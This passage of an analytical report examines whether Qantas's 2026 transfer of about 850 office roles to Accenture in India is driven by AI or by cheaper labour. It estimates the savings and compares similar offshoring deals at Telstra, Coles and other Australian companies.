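A better explanation may be that Qantas looks for savings every year. Its permanent "transformation" programme aims to find enough savings and extra revenue to offset inflation, including wage rises. The programme brought in A$393 million in 2023-24, A$423 million in 2024-25 and A$455 million in 2025-26, and the target for 2026-27 is about A$475 million. The August presentation listed "Enterprise process and AI Procurement optimisation" among its future sources of gains, and procurement is one of the first four departments in the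 Accenture deal. Qantas would probably have considered a deal like this even if fuel had been cheap, though the fuel shock may have made it harder to turn down.

### How large could the saving be?

Qantas spent A$5.645 billion on salaries, wages and other benefits in 2025-26 and had the equivalent of 29,175 full-time employees at the end of the year. That is an average of about A$193,000 each, including well-paid pilots. If each of the 850 roles cost that much and Accenture did the work for free, Qantas would save A$164 million a year, or 8% of its underlying profit. The real saving on wages is almost certainly much smaller.

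A closer estimate requires knowing how much more the same work costs in Australia than in India. Offshore Watch's *Qantas Airways*, a page on an anonymous website critical of offshoring, assumes that an Australian employee costs at least A$110,000 a year, including superannuation (compulsory pension contributions), and an offshore worker A$25,000. These are broad averages, not Qantas figures, and the site gives little information for checking them. The Australian figure is plausible for a junior or mid-level office job, but probably low for a head office that also employs accountants and experienced buyers.

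Qantas would pay more than A$25,000 per role, because that is roughly what an employer spends on the worker, and Accenture has to add managers, offices, computers and a profit. If these added 60%, the price would be A$40,000. Some of the work will stay with Accenture's teams in Australia, which raises the average. If a fifth of the work were done in Australia at A$140,000 per role and the rest in India at A$40,000, Qantas would pay an average of A$60,000 per role.

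The yearly saving is then:

roles moved × (Australian cost per role − price paid to Accenture per role)

Qantas must also pay one-off costs for redundancies and the handover. It spent A$33 million on redundancies in 2025-26 but has not said how many roles that covered, so the figure does not give a reliable cost per person.

The two cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. The low case assumes that 250 of the affected roles stay at Qantas with new duties, such as managing the contractor. The high case assumes that all 850 move, nearly all of them to India, and that the average role costs Qantas A$150,000, a figure between the Offshore Watch estimate and the company-wide average. The one-off costs are guesses.

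| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Roles moved | 600 | 850 |
| Cost of each role at Qantas | A$110,000 | A$150,000 |
| Price paid to Accenture for each role | A$60,000 | A$40,000 |
| Saving on each role | A$50,000 | A$110,000 |
| Yearly saving | A$30 million | A$94 million |
| One-off cost of each role moved | A$125,000 | A$80,000 |
| Total one-off costs | A$75 million | A$68 million |
| Time to recover the one-off costs | 2 years 6 months | About 9 months |

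The yearly saving would equal 1.5% of Qantas's 2025-26 underlying profit in the low case and 4.5% in the high case. After one-off costs, five years of savings with all the roles moved would leave Qantas ahead by A$75 million in the low case and A$400 million in the high case. Qantas would take longer than five years to reach those totals because the roles will move in waves.

Even in the high case, the saving would offset less than a quarter of the A$420 million that the fuel shock took from profit. But it would supply between 6% and 20% of the transformation target of A$475 million a year, so either amount would matter to the managers who have to meet it.

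The estimate depends most on the price per role. If Accenture needed 13 people to do the work of ten Qantas employees, and charged for each of them, the price per role in the low case would rise from A$60,000 to A$78,000 and the yearly saving would fall to about A$19 million. Mistakes that Qantas staff had to correct would reduce the saving further. But if Qantas cut a role because two teams were duplicating each other's work, it would save the role's whole cost, since it wouldn't pay Accenture to replace it.

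Savings on technology could matter as much as savings on wages. Cutting the airline's technology spending by 5% would save at least A$50 million a year, more than the wage saving in the low case. But Accenture and Qantas would have to retire old applications to make that cut, which is slower and less certain than paying lower wages.

### How much of the gain needs AI?

None of the savings in the table depends on AI. They come from paying less for people to do the same work.

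If software later replaced half of the transferred roles and Qantas stopped paying Accenture for them, Qantas would save another A$18 million a year in the low case (300 roles at A$60,000 each) or A$17 million in the high case (425 roles at A$40,000 each). The total annual saving would rise to A$48 million in the low case or A$111 million in the high case. About 63% of the low total, or 85% of the high total, would have come without any AI.

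These figures are a high estimate of AI's contribution, because they assume that the software costs nothing and that Accenture passes its entire benefit on to Qantas. If Accenture kept half of that benefit, 77% of the gain in the low case and 92% in the high case would require no AI.

But the result depends partly on Qantas moving the work before automating it. Qantas could instead have automated half the work in Sydney, where each role costs more, and moved none of it.

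| Yearly saving | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Move the work, automate nothing | A$30 million | A$94 million |
| Automate half in Sydney, move nothing | A$33 million | A$64 million |
| Move the work and automate half | A$48 million | A$111 million |

In the low case, automating half the roles in Sydney would save slightly more than moving all of them to India. The two savings overlap, because Qantas doesn't need to move a role that it has already automated. Qantas could therefore get most of the low-case gain from either automation or offshoring alone. In the high case, where the Australian roles are expensive and Accenture is cheap, offshoring would clearly save more than automation.

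In the first years of the contract, lower labour costs are a more dependable source of savings than automation. Qantas can start saving on wages soon after each handover, but most of the automation has to wait for better records and systems, and the airline has published nothing to show that it can automate half the work.

### What the share price shows

Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on 10 November, the day of the announcement, according to The Bull's *Qantas Shares Bounce 21% In Four Weeks, As Relief Rally Gathers Pace* (2026). Qantas has about 1.5 billion shares, so the rise added roughly A$890 million to its market value.

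The deal coincided with other good news. Brent crude had fallen to US$91 a barrel, and The Bull credited both cheaper oil and the restructuring for the rise in Qantas shares. The S&P/ASX 200, an index of large Australian companies, also closed up 1.1% after US President Donald Trump signalled that military action against Iran might not be necessary, according to RYT9's Thai market report, *ภาวะตลาดหุ้นออสเตรเลีย*. Earlier in the day, International Business Times' *ASX 200 Jumps 1.3% to Highest Level Since August* (2026) had attributed the market's gains to Wall Street and lower bond yields.

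Oil alone can move Qantas shares this much. On 3 November, a week before the deal, they rose 6.36% to A$9.36 as oil prices fell sharply on hopes of talks between the US and Iran (*Qantas Shares Climb 6% to Two-Month High as Oil Prices Tumble*, International Business Times, 2026). Shares in Virgin Australia, the airline's main domestic rival, rose nearly 9% the same day (*Virgin Australia Shares Soar Nearly 9% as Oil Plunge Promises Relief*, International Business Times, 2026). Virgin also buys jet fuel but gains nothing from Qantas's contract, so its share price movement on 10 November would help show how much of Qantas's rise that day came from oil.

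Qantas expected to use about 16.3 million barrels of fuel in the half-year to December. If the price fell by A$10 a barrel for the whole period, Qantas would save A$163 million before hedging. That is more than a full year's wage saving in the high case, which helps explain why investors watch oil so closely. The hedges would reduce the benefit, though Qantas says they still let it gain significantly when prices fall.

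The savings estimate gives another rough check on the rise in Qantas's market value. Qantas shares were trading at about ten times yearly underlying earnings per share. On that multiple, after 30% company tax and the one-off costs, the wage saving would be worth about A$160 million in the low case and A$610 million in the high case. Neither is enough to explain the A$890 million rise, or even the roughly A$740 million left after subtracting the general market rise. Investors may have expected savings on technology as well, or more transfers later. They may also have priced in part of the deal in August, when newspapers first reported it. The rise is consistent with investors welcoming the deal, but we can't tell from it how much they thought the deal was worth, or whether they expected the savings to come from AI or from lower wages.

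## Is AI the cause of the cuts or a cover for offshoring?

Qantas would save on wages in India whether or not AI did any of the work, yet Hudson's explanation to staff was mainly about technology. The ASU accused the airline of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", Jose and Chen reported for Reuters. Qantas did not respond to Reuters about AI washing, so part of its best defence has to be inferred.

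### The critics' case

Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, asked why other employees must first take over these jobs if AI is making them redundant. In the laundry example, software that could trace the missing blankets and pay the bill by itself would leave nothing for anyone in India to do. The Sydney clerk's role ends because an Accenture employee will do the same work for less. Gal concluded that the decision looked like conventional outsourcing, and that it showed how AI can help justify a restructuring before the technology has made anyone more productive.

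He also said a company might prefer to talk about AI because cutting jobs to save money invites criticism, while the same cuts can look innovative as part of an AI transformation. Blaming AI also gives an executive a reason that is "difficult to disprove", according to a comment in Quartz, and shifts responsibility to an outside force that seems unstoppable. Qantas needs a sympathetic explanation more than most companies because of its illegal sackings during the pandemic and its standing as the national airline.

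Some coverage adopted the airline's emphasis on AI. CNA's headline, *Qantas to cut 850 jobs as it rushes to keep pace with AI* (2026), did not mention India, and Information Age's headline attributed the cuts to an "AI overhaul".

Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation, warned that companies could use AI "simply as a cover to cut Australian jobs with no accountability". Her statement is milder than the ASU's because she was describing a risk, and she mentioned Qantas only when calling for transparency and genuine consultation. But accountability is a large part of the unions' concern. If technology ended the jobs, management can present itself as adapting to events, whereas hiring a contractor in India is a decision it could have made differently. The New Daily reported that the ASU wanted Qantas to invest in the technology locally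 instead. The union's New South Wales secretary, McFarland, said "If they can get away with it, anyone can", fearing that other employers would follow.

The word "launder" overstates the concealment, since Qantas said in the same announcement that most of the work would go to India, though it left out the difference in wages. Its denial in February that AI was replacing 30 head-office roles also counts slightly in its favour, because an airline in the habit of blaming AI for job cuts could have agreed with the union.

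The union has not been entirely consistent either. On the day of the announcement, Cowen said that "the cost of technology change should not be borne by the workers", which implies that technology is at least part of the cause. Two days later, Reuters reported the accusation of laundering.

### The reply Qantas could make

Qantas has stated some parts of a reply to Gal but has never put them together. The others are reconstructions.

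| Step in the reply | Has Qantas said it? |
|---|---|
| AI will transform the work after the transfer | Yes, in the announcement |
| Leading companies are changing fast, so Qantas can't stand still | Yes, in Hudson's email |
| Accenture will invest in data platforms and help redesign the work | Yes |
| Handing the work to Accenture is the quickest way to automate it | No, reconstructed |
| Expected AI is a good reason to move these roles now | Only in part: Hudson argued for urgency but did not explain why the roles had to move first |

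Taken literally, Gal's question is a decisive objection to the idea that AI has replaced 850 people, but that idea comes more from headlines than from Qantas. The airline did not claim that AI was already making the jobs redundant, and Gal himself noted that it had said automation would come afterwards.

Accenture's experience may plausibly let it standardise the work sooner than four departments that also have to keep up with their daily tasks, and its upfront investment in data platforms fits this reading. However, Accenture has not publicly committed to automating any process by any date. *Quartz* also cited January research by the advisory firm Forrester, which found that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to fill the roles. Qantas has not shown that it has such applications ready.

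Hudson's belief that AI will change office work is common among Australian managers. Reserve Bank of Australia economists surveyed more than 100 medium and large firms for *Technology Investment and AI* (2025). The firms expected their technology investments, especially in AI, to save labour over the long term, and they expected the roles and skills they needed to change substantially. Qantas is unlikely to have made up this expectation to suit the deal.

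A company that expects AI to shrink its back office has a good reason to stop recruiting clerks, but a weaker reason to transfer the work of those already there. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of 850 office staff resign or retire each year and the employer replaces none of them. After six years about 450 would remain, nearly halving the team without any dismissals. The departures would not exactly match the jobs that software could do, but an employer that expected AI to halve the work by the early 2030s could still make much of the reduction through a hiring freeze, without moving the work.

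### The deal without AI, and AI without India

One way to test the two accounts is to take away AI, then India, and ask what would be left of the plan.

If AI had stopped improving years ago, Qantas could still have saved tens of millions of dollars a year by paying less for the same work. Companies were sending back-office jobs to India long before ChatGPT. Jose and Chen noted that other large Australian employers have recently cut staff at home while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without explicitly mentioning AI in their announcements. Without AI, the Qantas deal would have been recognisably the same. Accenture might have invested less in the data platforms, though clean data is also useful for ordinary automation and reporting.

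If Qantas had had today's AI but could not send work abroad, it could still have hired Accenture to rebuild its systems, used its own technology staff in Adelaide, and automated the invoices in Sydney. In the low case of the rough savings estimate, automating half the Sydney roles would save about as much as moving all of them, though it would save clearly less in the high case. AI would therefore have made sense without moving work to India, but Qantas would probably have cut fewer roles and cut them later.

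Qantas could object that hiring Accenture means moving the work to India. If the Accenture employees who have run and automated this work for other clients are mostly in India, the airline could not easily buy their experience and keep the work in Sydney. Qantas has not made this argument, and lower wages are a large part of why Accenture put those teams in India.

Timing creates another difficulty for Qantas. In the low case, the airline would need two and a half years to recover the upfront cost of moving a role, or somewhat less if it would eventually have owed the redundancy pay anyway. If software took over the work a few months after the move, Qantas would have done better to wait. A manager would therefore hesitate to move a job that AI seemed about to take over, but would move it now for the lower wages if AI seemed five years away.

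The faster Hudson expects AI to advance, the less sense it makes to transfer the work to other people before automating it, unless the transfer is what makes automation possible. Her defence depends heavily on that last assumption, which is inferred from her argument.

### Explanations between cause and excuse

Several explanations fit the known facts about the Qantas cuts at least as well as the two that often sound like the only options in the debate, that AI caused the cuts or that it was invented as an excuse for them.

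Qantas may have wanted lower wages first and automation later, once the systems could support it. The first reports of Project iQ gave both aims, which suggests that AI was part of the plan before the airline had to defend it in public. If so, AI is a real aim but does not explain the first job cuts.

AI could also have prompted the decision without being the reason for it. An executive told to find uses for AI might ask consultants to review the back office, and they might report that most of the early savings would come from moving the work to cheaper staff. The review might not have happened without AI, but the company would have moved the work because wages were lower elsewhere.

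AI may also make offshoring easier. Tools that draft emails, summarise old cases and guide new employees through procedures reduce what a company loses when experienced staff leave. AI would then help Qantas move jobs out of Sydney without automating them. Qantas has not said that this played any part in its plan.

Even with complete information, it could be hard to name a single cause of the cuts. In the low case of the savings estimate, Qantas would save A$30 million a year by moving the work to India, A$33 million by automating half of it in Sydney, and A$48 million by doing both. If the board required savings of at least A$40 million a year, the plan would need both automation and offshoring. If it required only A$25 million, either would be enough. Managers could sincerely believe in AI in both situations, so their belief wouldn't show whether the cuts depended on it.

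The charge of AI washing is only partly right. Cheaper labour is probably the main reason for the first transfers, but Qantas attributed them only partly to AI, since Hudson also cited old software and efficiency. The fairest version of the charge is that Qantas spoke at length about AI, which sounds progressive, but hardly mentioned the labour savings that would come first.

The federal government has only partly sided with the unions. Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, said in a radio interview on 18 November that he was "very disappointed" by the offshoring at Qantas (Leigh, *Transcript*, 2026). When the presenter suggested that other companies were doing the same, he replied that the wider trend was "largely a move towards automation rather than towards offshoring". He gave no figures, and the Qantas plan doesn't illustrate his point well because the offshoring comes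 first. He added that call centres in India and the Philippines probably faced the greatest threat from AI over the coming decades. If the same is true of back offices, the Sydney staff will lose their roles to offshoring, and Accenture's staff in India will later lose work to AI.

### What the Reserve Bank and the government found

Official researchers have found only faint signs that AI is already eliminating office jobs across Australia, which makes Qantas's emphasis on AI harder to accept.

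In the week of the Qantas announcement, the Reserve Bank's assistant governor, Sarah Hunter, said there was little evidence so far that AI had had large effects on total employment in advanced economies. MacroBusiness' *Is the RBA worried about AI and jobs* (2026) quoted her speech at length. Most of the businesses the bank regularly interviews through its liaison program said that AI had not yet changed their headcount and that they did not expect it to over the next year. Hunter did see "tentative signs of adjustment". Employers were advertising fewer jobs in occupations more exposed to AI, and employment was growing more strongly in less exposed ones, particularly for younger workers. She said the differences were modest and it was too early to know whether AI was the reason.

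The interviews slightly weaken Hudson's claim of urgency, since most Australian firms apparently feel no such pressure on their staffing. But she was comparing Qantas with leading organisations around the world, and a survey of typical firms can't show what those leaders are doing.

*Monitoring Early Effects of AI on the Labour Market* (Major 2026), a staff note published on 9 November, ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how closely their tasks match what AI can do. It used scores from the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, then compared occupations with different levels of exposure before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Clerical and administrative workers are among the most exposed, so much of Qantas's back office would fall into that group.

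However, exposure measures only AI's potential to affect a job. An invoice clerk counts as highly exposed even if the employer has never bought an AI tool, and a tool that helps the clerk work faster might save the job. Major described his analysis as descriptive and did not claim to identify causes. He also noted that researchers overseas had tended to find weaker employment and hiring among young workers in exposed jobs, rather than more layoffs. Qantas is ending existing roles, many presumably held by experienced people, which does not match the pattern those researchers have linked to AI.

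The federal Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) went further and tried to estimate the size of the effect in *AI and employment in Australia*, published in July 2026. The report used quarterly employment figures for 355 occupations from February 2015 to February 2026. Employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI grew by 5.6% after November 2022, compared with 9.5% in the least exposed fifth.

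That gap alone proves little, because filing clerks and keyboard operators were already in decline before ChatGPT. The researchers built a statistical model to test whether growth in exposed occupations had fallen further behind its earlier trend. By February 2026, an occupation one standard deviation above average in exposure (more exposed than roughly five in six others) had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. For a group of 850 employees, that would be 17 jobs.

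The estimate held up in some checks. A few unusual occupations did not appear to be driving it, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how strongly each occupation normally reacts to the business cycle. It was also clearer in recent quarters than just after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if firms take time to adopt AI. But it was no longer statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it, when the researchers used either of two other measures of exposure, or when they left the COVID-19 period out of the earlier trend. DEWR treated the result as a reason to keep watching, not as clear evidence that AI had reduced employment.

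*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that prospects in occupations exposed to AI began to worsen before the chatbot's release in November 2022. A researcher who looks only at data from that date onward could therefore blame AI for a decline that was already under way. The paper suggests rising interest rates as one possible influence.

Australia's downturn now creates a similar complication. The Reserve Bank has raised interest rates five times this year, and unemployment reached 4.9% in October, according to MacroBusiness' *Labor market cracks, RBA done* (2026). It was 4.2% in February, when DEWR's figures end. Employers may be cutting office staff because business is slow. AI has also improved since February, so newer data could show a larger effect from it, but that effect will be harder to separate from the downturn's.

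### How often do companies' AI explanations hold up?

Evidence about companies' own decisions is more relevant to the Qantas dispute. The most useful is a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives around the world. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) used it to examine whether firms were reacting to AI they had or AI they expected. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, a newsletter article, 39% of the executives reported low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI, 21% reported large ones, and another 29% reported hiring fewer people. Only 2% reported large cuts tied to AI they had put into use, according to Cheapism.

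Large cuts based on expected AI were about ten times as common as large cuts based on working AI. If Qantas is like these firms, a sincere but untested expectation of AI is a likelier explanation than working software or an invented excuse. The survey can't show how many of the expectations were reasonable. The researchers also relied on what executives told them and did not audit public announcements, and an executive who prefers to attribute cuts to AI in a press release may do the same in a questionnaire.

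Other surveys suggest that large AI-related cuts are unusual. Executives in the US and Europe expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% over three years, according to a working paper that *The Irish Times* (2026) cited in August. At Qantas, 0.7% of the Australian workforce would be about 200 people, less than a quarter of the roles the deal affects. Both surveys could be right if many companies are making small cuts. *The Irish Times* also cited a paper that found the heaviest users of AI hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it, but noted that hiring had fallen dramatically in some exposed entry-level jobs.

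There is also little evidence that cutting staff improves the return on AI investment. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least US$1 billion. Angelo (2026) reported that 80% of the companies had cut staff, but that the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on investment. In March, Fortune (2026) described research on finance executives in which productivity gains from AI were still more hoped for than achieved. That supports Gal's point about restructuring before results, though it doesn't rule out results later.

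The consultancy Oxford Economics was more suspicious of companies' motives. In a January briefing that Fortune (2026) reported, it concluded that firms did not appear to be replacing workers with AI "on a significant scale" and suspected that some were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". It based the first claim on economic data but presented the second as a guess about motives.

The same limit applies to the Australian figures. They show how common an AI effect is among millions of workers, which helps in judging how surprising Qantas's explanation should be. But an average effect close to zero is compatible with a few companies making deep cuts because of AI, and Qantas could be one of them. And even if AI started eliminating office jobs everywhere, Qantas could still have signed this contract to save on wages.

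Employment statistics also cannot show whether AI or offshoring caused the cuts. Digital work that follows written rules is easy to automate and easy to send abroad, so the occupations most exposed to AI include many of those most exposed to offshoring. Whether a clerk's job moves to India or is automated, the statistics show one fewer clerical job in Australia. Many deals like this one could therefore make AI's effect look stronger in the next round of official research. To learn why Qantas signed, an outsider would need the business case its managers approved, with the savings they expected each year from wages and from automation.

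## How have similar Australian deals turned out?

Qantas's business case is private, but other large Australian companies have made similar deals. The oldest is a joint venture between Accenture and Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, which they announced 22 months before the Qantas deal. Most of the others date from 2026. These deals show how companies explain moving work abroad, but it is too early to tell how well the moves have turned out.

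### What Telstra and Accenture promised

Accenture owns 60% of the venture and Telstra 40%. Telstra announced the venture in January 2025, saying it would run for seven years, speed up Telstra's data and AI plans, modernise its data platforms and use AI agents to reinvent business processes. Telstra would also go from 18 data and AI suppliers to two joint ventures, this one and another with the analytics firm Quantium. Telstra would invest A$100 million a year, or A$700 million in all, according to Capital Brief's *Telstra and Accenture agree $700m global AI joint venture*.

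Telstra said it would offer the venture's employees, including the data and AI staff who had moved there, a role at Telstra when the seven years ended. But it expected the venture to become "more efficient and streamlined". TelecomTV's *Telstra to form AI joint venture with Accenture* noted that local press reports at the time suggested jobs would be cut.

The comparison with Qantas is imperfect. Telstra's venture employs data and AI specialists, whereas Qantas is handing over mostly general office work. Telstra also owns part of the venture, and Qantas has announced no such stake. But both companies said Accenture would help them adopt AI faster than they could alone.

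### The 209 roles and the "650"

Telstra and Accenture's AI and data joint venture began work in April 2025. On 10 February 2026, it proposed cutting 209 Australian roles. Some of the work would stop and some would move to Accenture's "specialist hub in India". The venture intended to hire fewer people offshore than it cut in Australia, according to Cyber Daily's *Telstra, Accenture AI and data joint venture to cull 209 jobs* (2026), but it has not confirmed how many jobs would move.

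Telstra told other staff about separate cuts the same day. Information Age's *Telstra to axe 800 more jobs, move some roles to India* reported that 631 roles would go from Telstra Enterprise, the division that serves businesses and governments. The Indian technology company Infosys would create 254 new roles, open to Telstra staff, and Telstra would create ten, for a net loss of 367. Telstra's own figure was 442 roles no longer required, which presumably includes cuts in other divisions. Adding the venture's 209 gives 651, the source of the "650 jobs" in many headlines.

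Information Age understood that the new Infosys roles would stay in Australia, though some reports gave the impression that most of the 650 were going to India. HCAMag's *Telstra flags hundreds of job cuts in fresh restructure*, for example, reported that Telstra would outsource "hundreds more to India". The Communication Workers Union argued in *Telstra's Mass Offshoring Gamble Puts Australian Jobs, Data and National Capability at Risk* (2026) that Infosys was setting up an Australian subsidiary to mask offshoring. Accenture was responsible for only the 209 in either case.

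Telstra said it had not proposed replacing any of the roles with AI. The Age's *Telstra to Cut 209 Jobs from AI Joint Venture* (2026) reported the same about the 209 roles at the venture. The union agreed, saying, "This isn't about AI taking people's jobs." So the first large cuts at a venture created to spread AI came from moving work and stopping some of it. Telstra had reasons to play down AI, since its chief executive, Vicki Brady, has acknowledged that Australians worry about its effect on jobs. But she had also told investors in May 2025 that AI would help shrink the workforce by 2030, so she was not avoiding the subject altogether.

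### What the venture has delivered

An unnamed source told iTnews in February that the venture had underperformed. It had reportedly fallen short in introducing AI-enabled services and in making new data platforms do everything the old ones did. The venture rejected this, saying it had made "strong progress", including retiring old platforms.

Six months later Brady told reporters that the venture was "absolutely delivering", according to Telstra's (2026) transcript of its annual results briefing. The venture aims to put Telstra in the top quarter of companies on a global benchmark of AI capability, and Brady said the company ranked in the second quarter. That ranking doesn't show how much the venture has added unless it is compared with Telstra's starting position. Brady also credited the venture with a central system for monitoring AI use across the company, and said Telstra was using more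 AI without spending more on it.

The most concrete progress is in reducing the number of data platforms. Telstra removed 15 in the year to June 2026, leaving 17, and is aiming for three, according to Telstra's *FY26 results* (2026). Brady did not attribute the whole reduction to the venture, but retiring old platforms is one of its main jobs. Qantas says it needs this kind of work. More than a year after the venture started, Telstra still had 14 platforms to remove to reach its target.

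Telstra's clearest results from AI itself seem to have come from outside the venture. Telstra's *Financial Results and Annual Report for the year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reported that an AI assistant in the company's customer app handles over a third of enquiries, but did not credit the venture. iTnews' *Telstra says AI cost-benefits need close examination* reported a 20% gain in software development productivity from GitHub Copilot, a coding tool that any company can buy. In the same article, Telstra's finance chief, Michael Ackland, warned that payments for software licences, cloud computing and AI services could cancel out the benefits.

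Telstra has not published how much the venture has saved. Its total headcount fell by 2,356, or 7.4%, in 2025, according to Information Age's *Telstra posts $1.2b half-year profit as 1,000 jobs cut*, but much of that came from restructuring Telstra Enterprise. Telstra spent about A$206 million on redundancies in the year to June 2026, roughly double its usual amount. The public figures don't show how much of the fall in headcount is due to Accenture or AI.

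At the August briefing, an ABC reporter said a Telstra employee had described a "secret strategy" of using staff in India to replace people who left human resources, finance and marketing. Brady said there was no such deliberate practice. Asked whether Telstra was talking to consulting firms about moving more head-office jobs to India, she said, "Not that I'm aware of, at the moment". The practice, alleged by one anonymous employee, would let a company offshore work without announcing redundancies.

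### Coles

Of the similar Australian deals, the one at the supermarket chain Coles involves work most like Qantas's. On 7 August 2026, three days after news of the Qantas talks broke, Coles confirmed that it was expanding an existing partnership with Accenture to cover some marketing, finance, human resources and technology roles. The work will go to Accenture's teams overseas and in Australia.

Coles has not said how many people it will make redundant. Black reported in *Supermarket giant raked over coals for shedding jobs* that the deal would affect "several hundreds" of roles, through redundancy, redeployment or retraining. According to Jha (2026) in *Coles to shift head office roles to India under expanded Accenture agreement*, the Australian Financial Review reported that up to 1,000 roles could move. Like Qantas, Coles pointed to its hiring elsewhere, saying new stores would create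 more than enough jobs to offset the cuts.

iTnews' *Coles' tech teams to be impacted as outsourcing to Accenture deepens* quoted at length a statement in which Coles said it needed "global skills and resources" to give customers the personalised digital shopping they expected, and that Accenture could provide these faster and at greater scale. Coles also said the deal would reduce costs. It did not mention AI in the statement. The digital shopping argument makes sense for technology staff and some of the marketing team, but it has little to do with paying suppliers or updating personnel files, for which cost is the more convincing reason.

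*Qantas, Coles turn to Accenture for AI push and offshore jobs* (Maguire, 2026) nevertheless associated Coles with AI in its headline. The article described the Coles deal as a way to strengthen "technology and digital capabilities", so the headline fits Qantas better.

Accenture already knew Coles's back office well from an earlier contract that included installing new procurement, human resources and finance software, according to techpartner.news' *Accenture wins Coles deal to implement Smarter Selling strategy*. The work was part of a strategy Coles unveiled in 2018. If the installation went to plan, Coles modernised these systems before moving the jobs, whereas Qantas intends to start moving jobs while its systems still need rebuilding. Coles should therefore find it easier to automate the work after the move, but this is still a prediction because its deal is only four months old.

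### Other companies moving work abroad

National Australia Bank (NAB) is expanding its own offices abroad. In March, its union said the bank was preparing to cut a net 170 roles from its Australian business division while adding 237 in India and Vietnam, according to an article by two business academics that UTS (2026) republished. NAB confirmed some changes but not the numbers. If the union is right, NAB would add more roles abroad than it cuts at home, though one would expect the reverse if AI were taking over the work. However, some of the new roles may involve new work.

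Officeworks, the office supplies chain, confirmed in May that some Australian jobs would go. The ABC reported that hundreds of technology, support and back-office roles could be at risk, with some moving to India and the Philippines and others replaced by AI. This is the only one of these cases where a report clearly separates jobs lost to offshoring from jobs lost to AI. Officeworks has not confirmed the split or given numbers for either.

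Woolworths cited foreign retailers' expansion in Australia to explain its June plan to offshore corporate jobs. In September it also confirmed that it would move about 130 customer service jobs from New Zealand to Australia, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Woolworths confirms plan to move 130 jobs to Australia* (2026). Workers First Union's *Woolworths set to ‘offshore’ 130 NZ jobs to make more money* (2026) reported that the company expected to gain NZ$4.1 million from the move by the 2029 financial year. Australian wages are generally higher than New Zealand's, so most of that gain probably comes from running one customer service operation instead of two.

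The hardware chain Bunnings announced the newest of these deals a week after Qantas. It will make about 230 technology employees redundant and let go about 120 contractors, and Tata Consultancy Services will do more of the work from India and the Philippines. Information Age's *Bunnings to axe 350 tech jobs in offshoring deal* (2026) reported that Bunnings gave "reducing the cost of technology delivery" as one of its reasons. Bunnings said about 500 technology staff would remain in Australia.

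| Company, 2026 | Australian roles | Where work is going | Reasons given | Was AI a stated reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telstra-Accenture venture, February | 209 | Partly to India | Faster data and AI work, lower costs | It is the venture's purpose, but AI would not replace the roles |
| NAB, March and May | Net cut of 170 in one division, according to the union | India and Vietnam | Efficiency, skills, competitiveness | Not in the reasons reported |
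| Officeworks, May | Possibly hundreds | Partly to India and the Philippines | Efficiency, skills, competitiveness | The ABC reported that AI would replace some roles |
| Woolworths, June | Probably hundreds | India and the Philippines | Foreign competition, lower prices | Not in the reasons reported |
| Coles, August | Several hundred | India and Accenture's Australian teams | Skills, speed, lower costs | Not in its quoted statement |
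| Bunnings, November | About 230 employees and 120 contractors | India and the Philippines | Skills, competition, lower costs | No, though wider use of AI is a company goal |

### Did automation follow?

Coles and Woolworths are moving much the same kinds of office work as Qantas without giving AI as a reason, which supports the view that Qantas might have made its deal even without AI. But the two retailers may still plan to use AI, and may prefer to talk about prices because so many people are worried about AI.

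Telstra International, a different part of Telstra, handed work over before transforming it because "transforming these processes internally would take years", according to Information Age's *Telstra International cutting jobs amid AI push*. Qantas has not given a reason for doing things in this order, though it could make the same argument. But there is not yet evidence from the main Telstra venture that bringing in Accenture makes the change much faster, and that venture began with specialists who already understood AI.

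None of these companies has published an example of work that moved abroad and was then automated. The Telstra venture's plan to hire fewer people in India than it cut in Australia isn't a clear example, because the venture said some of the work was no longer needed.

It is also too early to tell whether the jobs in India will disappear in turn. Accenture (2026) said in July that it had about 799,000 employees worldwide, but gave no figure for India. *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people without the right AI skills* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported that the company was letting go of some employees who lacked the AI skills it wanted. Accenture is also setting up a US$480 million venture with the Indian company Jio Platforms to develop AI products that automate business operations, according to Telecompaper's *Accenture, Jio launch USD 480 million JV to develop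 AI-based autonomous enterprise products*. The venture should start in mid-to-late 2027, around the time Qantas's first jobs move. Accenture expects to automate more office work, but this doesn't show that its Indian teams have shrunk.

### Is Australia losing its "corporate brain"?

In an article that UTS republished, Helena Li of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) and Vikas Kumar of the University of Sydney worry more about the kind of jobs moving abroad than the number. They argue that companies are now offshoring AI, analytics, cybersecurity and digital operations as well as routine processing. Companies learn about their customers and develop new products through this work, so Australia could keep the brands and customers but gradually lose the expertise behind them. Young people would also have fewer entry-level jobs in which to learn the skills that senior roles require.

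Li and Kumar acknowledge that technology workers are expensive and often hard to recruit in Australia, while India, Vietnam and the Philippines have large numbers of skilled engineers and data scientists. A company that can't fill a vacancy in Sydney may do better work with a team in India than with the job unfilled.

That reply is convincing when companies are filling vacancies, but less so when they are cutting existing jobs. The Telstra venture already employed data and AI specialists in Australia and proposed to cut 209 roles. Bunnings is also ending the jobs of existing technology staff. These companies may be getting cheaper or better skills, but they can't simply say that the skills were unavailable in Australia.

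The head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralston, raised a more immediate risk after the Bunnings announcement. He asked who in Australia would have "the access, authority and expertise" to restart a critical system if it failed. His organisation represents technology workers, so it has an interest in the answer, but a company can check whether its remaining staff could restore the system without the contractor.

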